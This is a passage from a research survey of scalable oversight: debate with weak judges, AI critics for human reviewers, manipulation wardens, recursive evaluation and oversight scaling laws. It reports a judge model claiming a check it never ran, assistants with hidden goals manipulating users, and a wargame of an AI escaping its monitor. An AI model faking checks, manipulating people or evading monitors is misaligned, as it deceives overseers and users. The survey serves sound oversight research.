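| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 83% | 82% | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 75% | 76% | 78% | 76% |

In the three pairings where debate worked, the critic was 11 to 15 points more accurate than the unaided judge. In the smaller Qwen pairing, the critic was barely more accurate, and gpt-oss-120B was less accurate than gpt-oss-20B, the judge it was meant to help. The paper's first condition for debate to work is therefore that the critic must classify answers better than the judge does alone.

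The second condition is that the judge must treat an objection as a claim to test. Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read transcripts and record whether the judge had checked anything itself. The three judges that benefited from debate had done so in 91% to 100% of their correct debate verdicts. For gpt-oss-20B, the rate fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate, and for Qwen3-4B from 67% to 53%. After a critic had spoken, these two judges more often just summarized what the debaters had said.

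The evidence for the second condition is weaker. No person checked the reviewer's labels. Both conditions also failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment doesn't show which one mattered. Oddly, gpt-oss-20B did far less checking in debates but was right just as often. In the table, the successful judges' accuracy was always within about three points of their critics', so an overseer who skipped the judge and copied the critic's verdict would have done about as well.

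Copying the critic works here because the critic is trying to be right. If it were trying to mislead, a judge who copied it would accept every false objection, while a judge who tested the objections might reject some. The experiment had no misleading critics, so it shows that a good critic can make a weaker judge more accurate, but it doesn't test whether the judge's checking would protect against a misleading one.

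### Two objections and what the judges did with them

In one programming problem, the program receives two numbers, n and s, and must produce a rooted tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s, or answer "No" if there is no such tree. A node's subtree is the node itself and everything below it.

The proposer's program answered "No" if s was below n or above the largest possible sum. The upper limit was right, but the lower limit should have been 2n − 1. Every node counts once in its own subtree, which gives n, and every node except the root also counts in the root's subtree, which adds n − 1. The sum is exactly 2n − 1 when every other node is attached directly to the root.

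Without a critic, the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, traced the examples from the problem statement and a trivial case with two nodes, ticked them off in a table, and approved the program. In the debate, the critic argued that the minimum sum of subtree sizes was 2n − 1. The judge worked this out for itself and tried n = 3 and s = 3. The minimum for three nodes is 5, so the right answer is "No". The program only rejects sums below its limit, which is 3 here, so it builds a star whose subtree sizes add up to 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. The judge changed its verdict and rejected the program.

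The judge only had to add three numbers and follow a few lines of code, without solving the problem or coming up with the bound itself. A critic is meant to reduce the judge's task to a smaller judgement like this one, and the judge got it right.

In the other example, gpt-oss-20B judged a much shorter program. The program sets m to 1, doubles it until it is at least n, and prints 4m. If n is 0, the doubling never starts and the program prints 4, but the right answer is 1. In its last speech, the critic correctly said that the program fails for n = 0, but wrongly added that it would print 0.

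The judge replied with a table of checks. In the row for n = 0, it wrote that the program has a special case for zero and prints 1, but the program has no such case. The judge rejected the objection with a stated confidence of 0.99.

Checking this objection was even easier than checking the one about trees, but the judge reported a check that it hadn't done. Lack of skill is an unlikely explanation, because a model that solves 59% of the contest problems by itself can very probably follow a three-line program for one input. An overseer who read only the verdict and its table couldn't tell that the check hadn't been done.

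Judges also made mistakes by checking the wrong thing. On the puzzles, nearly all the wrong answers they accepted were ones they had checked only against the proposer's own rule. In one consultancy, Opus 4.5 approved a grid with 165 wrong cells after checking only the parts that the consultant had already gone through. In the debate on the same puzzle, the critic objected that the answer contained the input grid more than once, then dropped the point. The judge returned to it, found that this never happened in the training examples, and rejected the answer. The dropped objection still helped because it gave the judge something to test besides the proposer's rule.

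### Telling a judge to check

The size of the gains depends partly on the judges' instructions. Elasky and colleagues originally told the code judges to distrust the proposer's defence and trace an example themselves. When they removed this advice, Qwen3.5-35B's macro-F1 in consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.77, while its score in debate barely changed. Debate's advantage over consultancy therefore fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, and they treat the lower figure as the safer estimate for this pair. They didn't repeat the puzzle experiments with simpler instructions, so the gains there may also be too high.

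The sceptical instructions had apparently led the judge to reject good programs. In one debate, the proposer and critic both correctly said that a program was right. The judge overruled them on the grounds that one line would overwrite the wrong element of a list, but the previous line prevents this. Kenton and colleagues had seen something similar in 2024, when asking judges to reason step by step before their verdict either made no difference or made them less accurate. Telling a judge to verify an answer doesn't give it the ability to do so, and may produce more elaborate mistakes. But simpler instructions aren't always better. They lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores, partly because it then wrote more verdicts in a form the software couldn't read.

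Using a stronger judge also reduced the gain. With Qwen3.5-122B as judge, the same model as the debaters, debate was ahead by 3.3 points under the original instructions and by a non-significant 1.9 points under the simpler ones. Scores in debate stayed about the same, but the stronger judge did better without the critic.

Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. Debate helped in both puzzle pairings but in only one of the three code pairings, so the kind of task may matter as much as either condition. All the tasks also had answer keys, unlike the research plans and experiments that people would want help with.

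Outside code and logic puzzles, debate can fail when a correct answer comes with faulty reasoning. The blog post *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes pilot debates on competition mathematics problems scored only by the final answer. Models often reached the right answer through nonsensical steps, even on olympiad problems from the previous few months, which they were unlikely to have memorised. In such cases, a critic can correctly expose a bad step and lead the judge to reject a correct answer. One failing input is enough to show that a program is wrong, but a judge who finds a faulty step in an argument also has to know whether the conclusion holds without it, which may take expert knowledge.

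### Does it help to let the proposer reply?

The critic's first statement accounted for nearly all of the benefit. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only that statement agreed with judges who saw the full debate on 94% to 99% of answers. Kenton and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between one round of debate and three. If this held generally, an overseer could ask for one critique and skip the rest of the debate.

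But *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports a different result for debaters that are learning from the judge's verdicts. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, with a model as the judge.) The study compared three formats with a weakened judge: the answer alone, the answer with a critique, and the answer with a critique and a reply. Each added turn kept the judge's verdicts closer to the truth during training and made the trained model more accurate on held-out test problems. Training with the weakened judge and the reply led to nearly the same final accuracy as training with a standard judge that saw the critique but no reply.

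These findings are compatible because the debaters in the other two experiments had not trained against their judges. They had not learned to exploit the judges, so a proposer's reply had little to correct. A reply is much more valuable when the critic has learned which false objections a judge will believe. Elasky and colleagues themselves say only that replies didn't change verdicts at test time.

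### Letting the advisers settle the question

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* that a weak judge should not have to pick a winner. In their protocol, two advisers who gave different answers look for the specific point they disagree on. After reading each other's arguments, each may keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and the judge then gives the final answer.

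The test used 620 expert-level questions from GPQA, the similar but broader SuperGPQA, and Humanity's Last Exam. On each question, exactly one of the two advisers had started with the right answer. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, both much weaker than the advisers.

| What the judge had | Correct answers (average) |
|---|---|
| No help | 19.6% |
| A debate between the advisers | 49.2% |
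| Separate arguments from the two advisers | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

Accuracy rose by about 30 points because the debates narrowed the options to two answers, one of which was always right. A judge choosing between them at random would have scored 50%, and on average the debates gave these judges no useful help in choosing. On Humanity's Last Exam, both judges scored below 50% with both pairs of advisers.

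Disagreement resolution did better because the advisers, rather than the judge, usually chose the answer. The advisers agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini adopted the agreed answer in 605 of 607. The 62.1% accuracy therefore mostly reflects how often the advisers settled on the correct answer, rather than the judge's ability. Always taking the first answer of whichever adviser was more accurate on that set of questions would have scored 64.6%, though an overseer would need the advisers' track records to know which adviser to choose.

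Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and say that a dishonest adviser would be a problem for both protocols. Disagreement resolution protects the judge even less than debate does, because once the advisers agree, neither points out errors in the answer. Disagreement resolution also lost its advantage with stronger judges, which did somewhat better with debate.

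### When the judge is too weak

Elasky and colleagues say in a June 2026 rewrite of their post that debate helps when the judge is above a capability threshold. That threshold can't be the ability to solve the tasks, because Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight but gave the right verdict on 92% of the answers after a debate. The premise that checking an answer takes the same ability as finding it is far from true on these puzzles, since the model could test a proposed rule against the example grids much more reliably than it could find the rule.

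The two failed pairings also don't show what happens below the threshold, because the critic in both had little or nothing to offer, and even an excellent judge would have gained little. The experiments with Gemma 7B and with expert-level questions come closest. Gemma 7B did no better with debates than alone, even when the debaters could quote from a hidden article, and the judges of debates on expert-level questions did no better than chance. In those cases, strong models had argued for the right answer, but the judge couldn't tell it was right. For such a judge, the circularity objection is correct in practice, at least with the debaters these studies used.

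An overseer who can't assess what the debaters say gains nothing from longer debates. She can adopt the verdict of the best critic available, but then her decisions are only as good and as honest as that critic. She can check some objections with a mechanical test instead of her own judgement. For example, running the three-line program with n = 0 would have settled the dispute that gpt-oss-20B got wrong, but the judges in that experiment had to trace the code themselves.

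She can also check beforehand whether she is below the threshold. Elasky and colleagues recommend taking a small sample of tasks with known answers, comparing the critic's verdicts with the unaided judge's, and reading some debates to see whether the judge actually tests the objections. This applies Goldman's track-record test to the judge as well as the expert. For research plans or long experiments, someone would first have to establish which answers are right.

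## Critiques as help for human reviewers

A critic searches for flaws, so the reviewer only has to recognise the real ones. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) gives an example from code review. ChatGPT was asked for a function that opens files only inside the folder "/safedir", and it wrote one that checks whether the file's path starts with "/safedir". The critic objected that somebody could get around this check by giving another folder a similar name. A reviewer could easily miss this flaw, but once the critic has pointed it out, she can see that "/safedir2/passwords" also starts with "/safedir".

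Sometimes a reviewer lacks the skill needed to recognise a flaw even when a critique points it out. Suppose an AI system says that a court would admit a witness's statement, and a critic replies that the statement is hearsay and no exception covers it. A reviewer who never studied law now knows what the dispute is about, but not which claim is right. She can look up the exceptions and still be unable to tell whether the facts fit one. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that some tasks may have no easier subtask to delegate. To judge a plan for solving climate change, a reviewer may need answers to hard economic questions, and judging those answers may require predictions about the effects of climate change.

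### Summaries with planted flaws

Saunders and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained a model to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. They asked people to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, and others saw up to eight critiques from the model. The model wrote some of the summaries and people wrote the rest, including a set with a deliberately hidden flaw. People found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without them.

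Reviewers who were given critiques might have copied down bad ones. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the listed flaws valid when reviewers had critiques, and 73% when they didn't. But reviewers with critiques listed more flaws, so the number of valid ones per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, and the percentages imply that invalid ones rose too, from about 0.23 to 0.39. These summaries were all flawed, so a false objection couldn't make anyone reject a good one. Reviewers with critiques also found fault with 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% without critiques, but nobody knew how many of those summaries were really flawed.

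The readers had the whole text, and the task took ten minutes at most. They could have found most of these flaws by reading more carefully, so the critiques mainly made up for limited attention.

### CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues moved to work that OpenAI already paid people to do. They trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model, to criticise code written by ChatGPT. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs and describe each one, so that the errors would be known. They also asked the contractors to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts.

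Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, reviewed the altered code, spending about 50 minutes on each program. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues think that people did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and secondarily because they lacked some relevant knowledge, for example of a particular Python library.

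The raters who compared critiques could read a description of the known bug, so their preferences show which critiques were good, but not whether a reviewer without the description would have believed them. The human-model teams are better evidence on that. Contractors in these teams started from CriticGPT's comments and could keep, edit or delete them, or add their own. Their reviews were more complete than those of contractors working alone and about as complete as CriticGPT's, with fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's. The contractors therefore mostly deleted the right comments, which they had the skill to do because they were programmers.

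The team also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that one reviewer had rated flawless, most of which contained no code. When the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases decided the answer deserved a much lower rating. Second reviewers without a critique did so only 6% of the time. This comparison overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and because some reviewers may have believed a bad critique. About three in four of the critic's complaints didn't persuade the second reviewer that anything was seriously wrong.

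### What a critic's silence is worth

A critic that reports nothing may have missed a flaw. Suppose 20 of 100 programs are flawed, and the critic flags 60% of the flawed programs and none of the others. It will report nothing on 88 programs, 8 of which are flawed, so its silence lowers the chance of a flaw from 20% to about 9%. Silence is weaker evidence against the kinds of flaw that the critic is bad at finding, and the reviewer can't learn which kinds those are from an average detection rate. McAleese and colleagues, for example, did not look at complex bugs spread over many lines.

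A critic may also notice a flaw without stating it. Saunders and colleagues tested this by comparing two ways of choosing the better of two summaries written by the same model. In the first, they chose the summary to which the model gave the lower probability of containing a flaw. In the second, they had the model criticise both summaries, asked people to rate how valid and severe the critiques were, and chose the summary whose critiques were rated less valid and severe. Choosing by probability worked better, and the gap did not shrink in larger models. This suggests that the model had information about the summaries that it left out of its critiques.

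That information may not have been about specific flaws, since the model could also have picked up on clues such as writing style. The gap was reversed on two of four artificial tasks, addition and reading-comprehension questions. An overseer could ask for the probability as well as the critique, but if the model reports a probable flaw without saying what it is, she has nothing to check.

### How more detection can mean less accuracy

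A critic that lists more problems is more likely to find the real one, but also more likely to invent one. McAleese and colleagues found a way to adjust this trade-off, but did not know which setting would help reviewers most. A made-up example shows why the setting matters. A reviewer judges 100 programs, 20 of them flawed, first alone and then with a critic that reports many problems.

| | Reviewer alone | Reviewer with critic |
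|---|---|---|
| Flawed programs she rejects (of 20) | 8 | 14 |
| Sound programs she rejects (of 80) | 4 | 14 |
| Correct verdicts (of 100) | 84 | 80 |

The critic helps the reviewer catch six more flawed programs but leads her to reject ten more sound ones. She is now no more accurate than someone who approves everything. The critic may still be worth using if approving a flawed program does much more harm than rejecting a sound one.

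In general, suppose a share $a$ of the AI's answers are right, and the reviewer rejects a fraction $w$ of the wrong answers and a fraction $r$ of the right ones. Compared with accepting everything, her accuracy changes by

$$(1-a)\,w - a\,r,$$

which is positive only if $w/r > a/(1-a)$. If 80% of the answers are right, she must be more than four times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. If 95% are right, she must be more than 19 times as likely. Helping a reviewer to improve on the AI therefore gets harder as the AI gets better, even if her ability to tell right from wrong stays the same.

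### When people know that the AI is usually right

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could improve on an AI system they knew was right most of the time. Unlike the consultants in most debate experiments, this AI gave its own answer. It was right 75% of the time, so anyone who always deferred to it would have scored 75%.

In the first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They guessed, talked to GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and answered again. Half first read arguments the model had written for both answers.

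Participants' accuracy rose from 55–56% to 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by deferring to the model. Those who read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but the arguments had no significant effect on how much people improved. The arguments did help on questions the model got wrong, although this finding comes from an exploratory analysis and each participant saw only one such question.

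Participants correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the model got wrong, or 37.5%. Given their overall score, they must have rejected about 18% of its right answers. They were therefore about twice as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, but to score higher than a model that is right 75% of the time, they needed to be more than three times as likely. In 20 of the 72 successes, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants had caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Looking for contradictions would not work against a model that is consistently wrong.

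Participants in the second study had more time and better sources. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, paid them at least $840 each, and had them answer 48 questions on similar topics over several weeks. For each question, participants read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then searched the web for about 20 minutes without using AI. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to research while checking its answer. For a Lojban translation, the list included looking up "klaku" and "krixa", which GPT-4 translated as "cry" and "scream".

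The lists didn't help. People who had them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who saw only GPT-4's answer. According to the published figures, the effect was between about three points worse and one point better. Ten other people who searched the web without seeing any AI answer also averaged 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main study. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, but reading GPT-4's answer doesn't seem to have helped much.

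Participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research than before it, even when the answers were wrong. In the conference version of *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) quote one participant who found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI was right. That would be good reasoning if a search was likely to turn up the error. But experts who reviewed the lists for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong thought that only 39% of the items would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. A participant could therefore research several items properly and find nothing against GPT-4, which would be only weak evidence that its answer was right.

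The lists also made people slower to accept GPT-4's right answers, but no more sceptical of its wrong ones. The lists reduced accuracy only among the first 67 participants. Later participants received $15 for each correct answer and slightly different instructions, and the lists made no difference to their accuracy.

These results cover two simple kinds of help, and a debate with several rounds might do better. But Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which people using an oversight method had beaten people who only read a modern frontier model's answer.

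A 2022 result from Bowman and others is less encouraging than it first looked. They reported that people chatting with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the transcripts and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people did best when they talked to the model least. They suspect that many participants answered what they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Someone who knows the answers to 40% of the questions, and defers on the rest to a model that gets 70% of those right, would score 82% without checking anything. Her advantage over the model alone disappears once the model knows everything she does. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because harder questions may also lead to longer conversations.

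### Did the reviewer find the actual error?

Another weakness of scoring only the final verdict is that a reviewer can reject a wrong answer for a bad reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents five datasets of long worked solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and other expert subjects. Experts or the datasets' builders marked solutions as correct or flawed, and most of the flawed ones include a note describing or locating the error. Researchers can then test both whether a critic or reviewer recognizes that a solution is flawed and whether they can identify the actual error.

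A model's ability to spot flawed solutions can differ a lot from its ability to name the error. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at naming the error. The hardest test used 294 arguments that reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons. The best model identified the flaw in 40% of cases, and human programmers in 26%. Some of these cases may be ambiguous, since the experts often disagreed. Another weakness is that a Claude model decided whether two descriptions referred to the same error.

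An experimenter could use these notes to check whether a critic helps people by showing them real errors or by making them suspicious in general. General suspicion also makes people reject more flawed answers, but it doesn't help them tell true objections from false ones.

### Evidence or a verdict

How a tool presents its findings can matter as much as what it finds. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans, warns that a persuasive explanation might lead people to always defer to the AI, which would defeat the purpose of having a human reviewer. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) with raters who fact-checked single sentences from Gemini's replies to users.

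An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right about 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, and individual human raters about 75.1%. The fact-checker judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed on the verdict. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of human raters was right 71.3% of the time. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3% when people judged these sentences and the AI judged the rest. To improve on the AI's accuracy on these sentences, reviewers have to be about 1.5 times as likely to reject a wrong verdict as a right one, compared with about seven times for the full set.

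Jain and colleagues then showed different groups of raters different parts of the AI's work on the uncertain sentences. Raters who saw its search results and the quotations it selected were more accurate than unaided raters when the AI was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no less accurate when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). Raters who also saw its reasoning and verdict were about 86% accurate when the AI was right, but significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Showing raters two opposing arguments, as in a short debate, made no clear difference in either case.

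A rater who is shown a quotation can compare it with the sentence and judge for herself. Showing her only quotations also makes the AI's mistakes matter less, since it can draw the wrong conclusion from good quotations. If she sees its reasoning and verdict, she has to decide whether to trust them, and on these sentences the AI was less reliable than she was. But quotations help mainly when the rater lacks access to sources. Recchia's participants could find plenty of legal sources online and still not know how to apply them.

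The combined system reached 91.3% accuracy when the human raters were given quotations. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because many of these raters could have taken part in the earlier rounds. Individual raters without help later scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%. By then the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence together made raters less accurate.

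### Warnings about the adviser

A critic can also comment on the adviser's behaviour instead of the advice. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) had 120 people make four decisions with an AI assistant: whom to hire, which files to let a coding program open, which business plan to present and which fund to invest in. In two of the four, chosen at random, the assistant had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with a high fee. For some participants, a weaker model called a warden read the conversation and privately warned them of possible manipulation.

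Assistants with a hidden goal achieved it 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. With honest assistants, the warden's false alarms made people less likely to make the appropriate decision, by 8.6 points on average. If every bad decision counts the same, the warden does more good than harm only when more than about a fifth of assistants are manipulative, since a 35.0-point gain on one assistant in five roughly balances an 8.6-point loss on the other four. This may overstate the harm, because some people the warden made wary of an honest coding assistant still shared the files the assistant needed and withheld only the rest.

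Goldman observed that an outsider can often see bias in human experts without knowing their subject, which may be why a weaker model was useful here. The participants also had the information they needed to decide for themselves, such as the candidates' profiles and each fund's odds and fees. The warden was least effective in hiring, where the 19-point reduction was not statistically significant. It also misclassified honest discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as manipulation, and participants could recognise that mistake only by judging the candidates themselves.

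## Using checked AI systems to check the next ones

A critic or a warden is an AI system too, so people have to check it before relying on it. In recursive evaluation, people check one AI system on tasks they understand, then use it to help check a second system on harder tasks. The second then helps them check a third. If this works, people could oversee systems whose output they could not judge alone.

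### Recursive reward modelling

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed a version called recursive reward modelling. The reward model is the second model in RLHF, which learns to predict people's preferences. The recursive version repeats RLHF on harder and harder tasks:

1. People rate the first system's work on tasks they can judge directly, and developers train it on those ratings.
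2. The first system helps people rate the work of a second system, which does a harder task. It might look up facts, summarise a long output or solve a small problem that the overseer has carved off.
3. The second system helps people rate a third, and so on.

Suppose developers want a system that writes fantasy novels. Reading and rating whole novels takes too long, so AI assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the prose. Most educated people could do these jobs, so they can also train the assistants to do them.

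The method relies on Leike's principle that evaluation is easier than generation, at least for many tasks. Leike and colleagues accept that this can fail for yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer may take as much work as finding it, but they think the advantage returns if the system also has to explain its answer. Each step also needs several other things to be true:

- The helper's task is simpler and narrower than the task of the system it helps to check.
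- The parts that the helpers check cover everything that matters.
- The overseer can combine the helpers' reports into a sound verdict on the whole.
- The helper's mistakes do not cause larger mistakes in the next system.

Here the circularity objection becomes a regress. The overseer can't judge the third system's work, so she relies on a report from the second. To judge that report, she needs either the missing ability or help from the first system, which she also has to judge. The regress ends there, because she could judge the first system's work directly. Leike and colleagues compare the argument to a proof by induction. If the first system is sound, and every sound system leads to a sound successor, every system in the chain is sound.

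Someone who presses the objection therefore has to deny one of those two claims. The claim about successors is harder to establish, because it has to hold at every step while the overseer does a smaller share of the checking. A particular problem is that the assistants may not check everything that matters. If none of them checks whether the novel copies an existing book, a plagiarised novel can get full marks. Leike and colleagues suggest having one system list what needs checking and another point out what the list omits. That would help with omissions the overseer recognises once she hears them. Their paper leaves open whether errors accumulate along the chain.

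### Summarising books by parts

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues tried a simple form of this at OpenAI in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). They used GPT-3, which could read only about 1,500 words at a time, to summarise novels averaging over 100,000 words. Current models can read a whole novel at once, but the experiment is still a good example of what goes wrong when people judge only parts.

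A program cut each book into pieces, and the model summarised each piece. The program then joined several summaries for the model to summarise again, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. It also gave the model summaries of the earlier text. The team trained the model on example summaries written by people and on people's comparisons of pairs of the model's summaries.

The raters compared each summary only with the text the model had been given to summarise, which at the higher levels was itself a set of summaries. A rater could therefore judge a summary of half a novel without reading any of the novel. Wu and colleagues estimate that having people read the whole book for each judgement would have cost over 50 times as much.

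To test the result, Wu and colleagues had two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, write a summary and rate the model's summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and just over 15% scored 5. On average, its summaries were much worse than the human ones. Scores for whole books were also significantly lower than scores for any of the steps, which they attribute to errors adding up from one level to the next.

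Raters who judge one step at a time can't see some of these errors, so the final summary can be wrong even if every rater judges her own step correctly. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the heroine's hand, and the model summarized this as asking for "her hand in marriage". The rest of the chapter shows that he wants a dance. A rater who saw only the passage could easily approve the summary, and a rater one level up would see only the mistaken summary. Similarly, an early detail in a mystery may matter only because of the ending, and resentment may build through moments too minor to include in any chapter summary.

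More training on the higher levels didn't fix this. Models trained on all levels did no better than models trained only on the opening pieces of each book and the first summary that combined them.

The judgement left to the raters was easy, since they only had to compare a summary with a fairly short text. The method handled the rest, including dividing the book into parts, and it failed at that step. This was only an access gap, because a rater with enough time could have read the book and found the mistake. If the overseer lacked the skill to judge the whole, as with a long research project, she might never learn that the parts did not fit together.

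### Is a critique of a critique easier to judge?

An overseer who can't judge an answer could also keep the whole task in view and judge a critique of the answer instead. If that is too hard, she could judge a critique of the critique. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether judging gets easier at each level.

They began with 32 graduates and five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams in English, Chinese, mathematics and reasoning. Some participants answered the questions. Others read two of those answers, wrote a critique and gave their own answer. Still others read two critiques, along with the original answers, and did the same. In mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% to 83% and then to 91%. It also rose at both steps in the other four sets.

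A critique of a critique builds on two answers and two critiques, so it takes about as much work as five separate answers. Wen and colleagues therefore compared it with majority votes that took the same total effort. In mathematics, the best such vote scored 87%, two to three questions fewer than critiques of critiques. On the other four sets, the two methods scored within one question of each other. Most of the benefit may have come from more people working on each question, rather than from critiques being easier to judge.

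The same participants then reviewed the work of two AI models on harder questions, on which the models did better than people working alone. The table shows how often the participants were right and, in brackets, the difference from the accuracy of the AI output they were reviewing.

| Questions and model | People alone | Reviewing AI answers | Reviewing AI critiques | Reviewing AI critiques of critiques |
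|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 43.8% | 53.1% (+7.0) | 56.3% (+8.6) | 54.7% (+3.9) |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B | 43.8% | 68.8% (+5.5) | 70.3% (+8.6) | 65.6% (+1.6) |
| English, Qwen2.5-7B | 34.4% | 59.4% (+7.0) | 67.2% (+5.5) | 64.1% (−0.8) |
| English, Qwen2.5-72B | 34.4% | 67.2% (+1.6) | 64.1% (−1.6) | 71.9% (+3.9) |

People usually improved on the AI output, but in three of the four cases their accuracy peaked when they reviewed critiques and fell at the next level up. The percentages are consistent with sets of 64 questions, so most of these differences come to a few questions.

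The choice of questions also made the reviewers' job easier. Wen and colleagues left out every question that the model always got right or always got wrong. On the remaining questions, two of the model's answers would often disagree, which gave reviewers a clue. Disagreement had also helped Recchia's participants, but reviewers wouldn't have this clue if the model were consistently wrong.

Models that reviewed their own work gained much less than people did. Another level of review rarely led Gemma 2 9B or Qwen2.5 14B to the right answer when everything below it was wrong. Qwen's critiques ended with the right answer 55.5% of the time when one of the two answers was right, but only 1.1% of the time when both were wrong. Gemma's critiques ended with the right answer 13.6% of the time when both answers were wrong, and the rate was only 4.8% at the next level when both critiques were wrong.

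### The odds that a whole chain succeeds

In a chain where every step has to succeed, the probabilities multiply. If five independent steps each succeed 90% of the time, all five succeed with probability $0.9^5$, or 59%. At 99% per step, the chain succeeds 95% of the time.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how the chance of success depends on the difference in ability between an overseer and the system it checks. They had language models play four games, each between a "Guard", which does the overseeing, and a "Houdini", which tries to get past it:

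- In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which other player is secretly eliminating them.
- In debate, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are Houdinis.
- In the code game, Houdini hides a fault in a program that still passes its tests, and the Guard has to flag it.
- In the wargame, a model plays an AI system that tries to escape from a fictional company, another plays its monitor, and a third decides what happens.

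They measured ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. A Guard rated $E_G$ beats a Houdini rated $E_H$ with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and a player 400 points ahead wins 10 games in 11. Each model received one rating as Guard and another as Houdini. Engels and colleagues measured a model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between chatbots' replies. In Mafia, debate and the wargame, Guard ratings rose faster with general ability than Houdini ratings did. In the code game, Houdini ratings rose faster, mainly because weaker models often failed to write a working fault.

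They then calculated what would happen if a trusted model oversaw a somewhat stronger one, which became the trusted overseer of the next. More steps make each gap smaller but add more chances to fail. Suppose the final system is 600 general points above the first Guard, and each general point adds one point to a model's rating in either role. The chain's chance of success then depends on how many points the Guard is ahead in the game when both players have the same general ability:

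| Steps | Guard 500 points ahead | Guard 200 points ahead | Guard level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.0% | 9.1% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 57.7% | 13.0% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 61.2% | 12.5% | 1.4% |
| 4 | 60.6% | 10.7% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 58.8% | 8.7% | 0.4% |

With three steps, each system is 200 general points above its overseer. A Guard with a 500-point advantage is then 300 points ahead at each step, so it wins each game 85% of the time and all three 61% of the time ($0.85^3$). A Guard with no advantage should take a single step, because each extra step adds another game it could lose. So a chain mostly helps when the game already favours the overseer.

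Engels and colleagues estimate success rates of 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the code game and 9.4% for the wargame, given the measured ratings, a 400-point gap in general ability and the best number of steps. They estimate 51.7% for debate, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time. The rates fall further as the gap grows.

The models in this study played only single games, with instructions to deceive, and the figures for a chain are calculated from those games. The calculation treats a Houdini that loses as fit to be the next Guard, but catching a model trying to escape is no reason to trust it afterwards. Developers would have to retrain the model and check that the retraining worked, and the games include neither. These figures are therefore better evidence about how steps combine than about the risk from any real system.

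Engels and colleagues also acknowledge that real steps may depend on one another. If five steps each succeed 90% of the time and any single failure ruins the chain, the chain can succeed anywhere from 50% of the time (when no two steps ever fail together) to 90% (when all five always fail together). The 59% figure assumes that the steps are independent, so it is too pessimistic if they tend to fail together.

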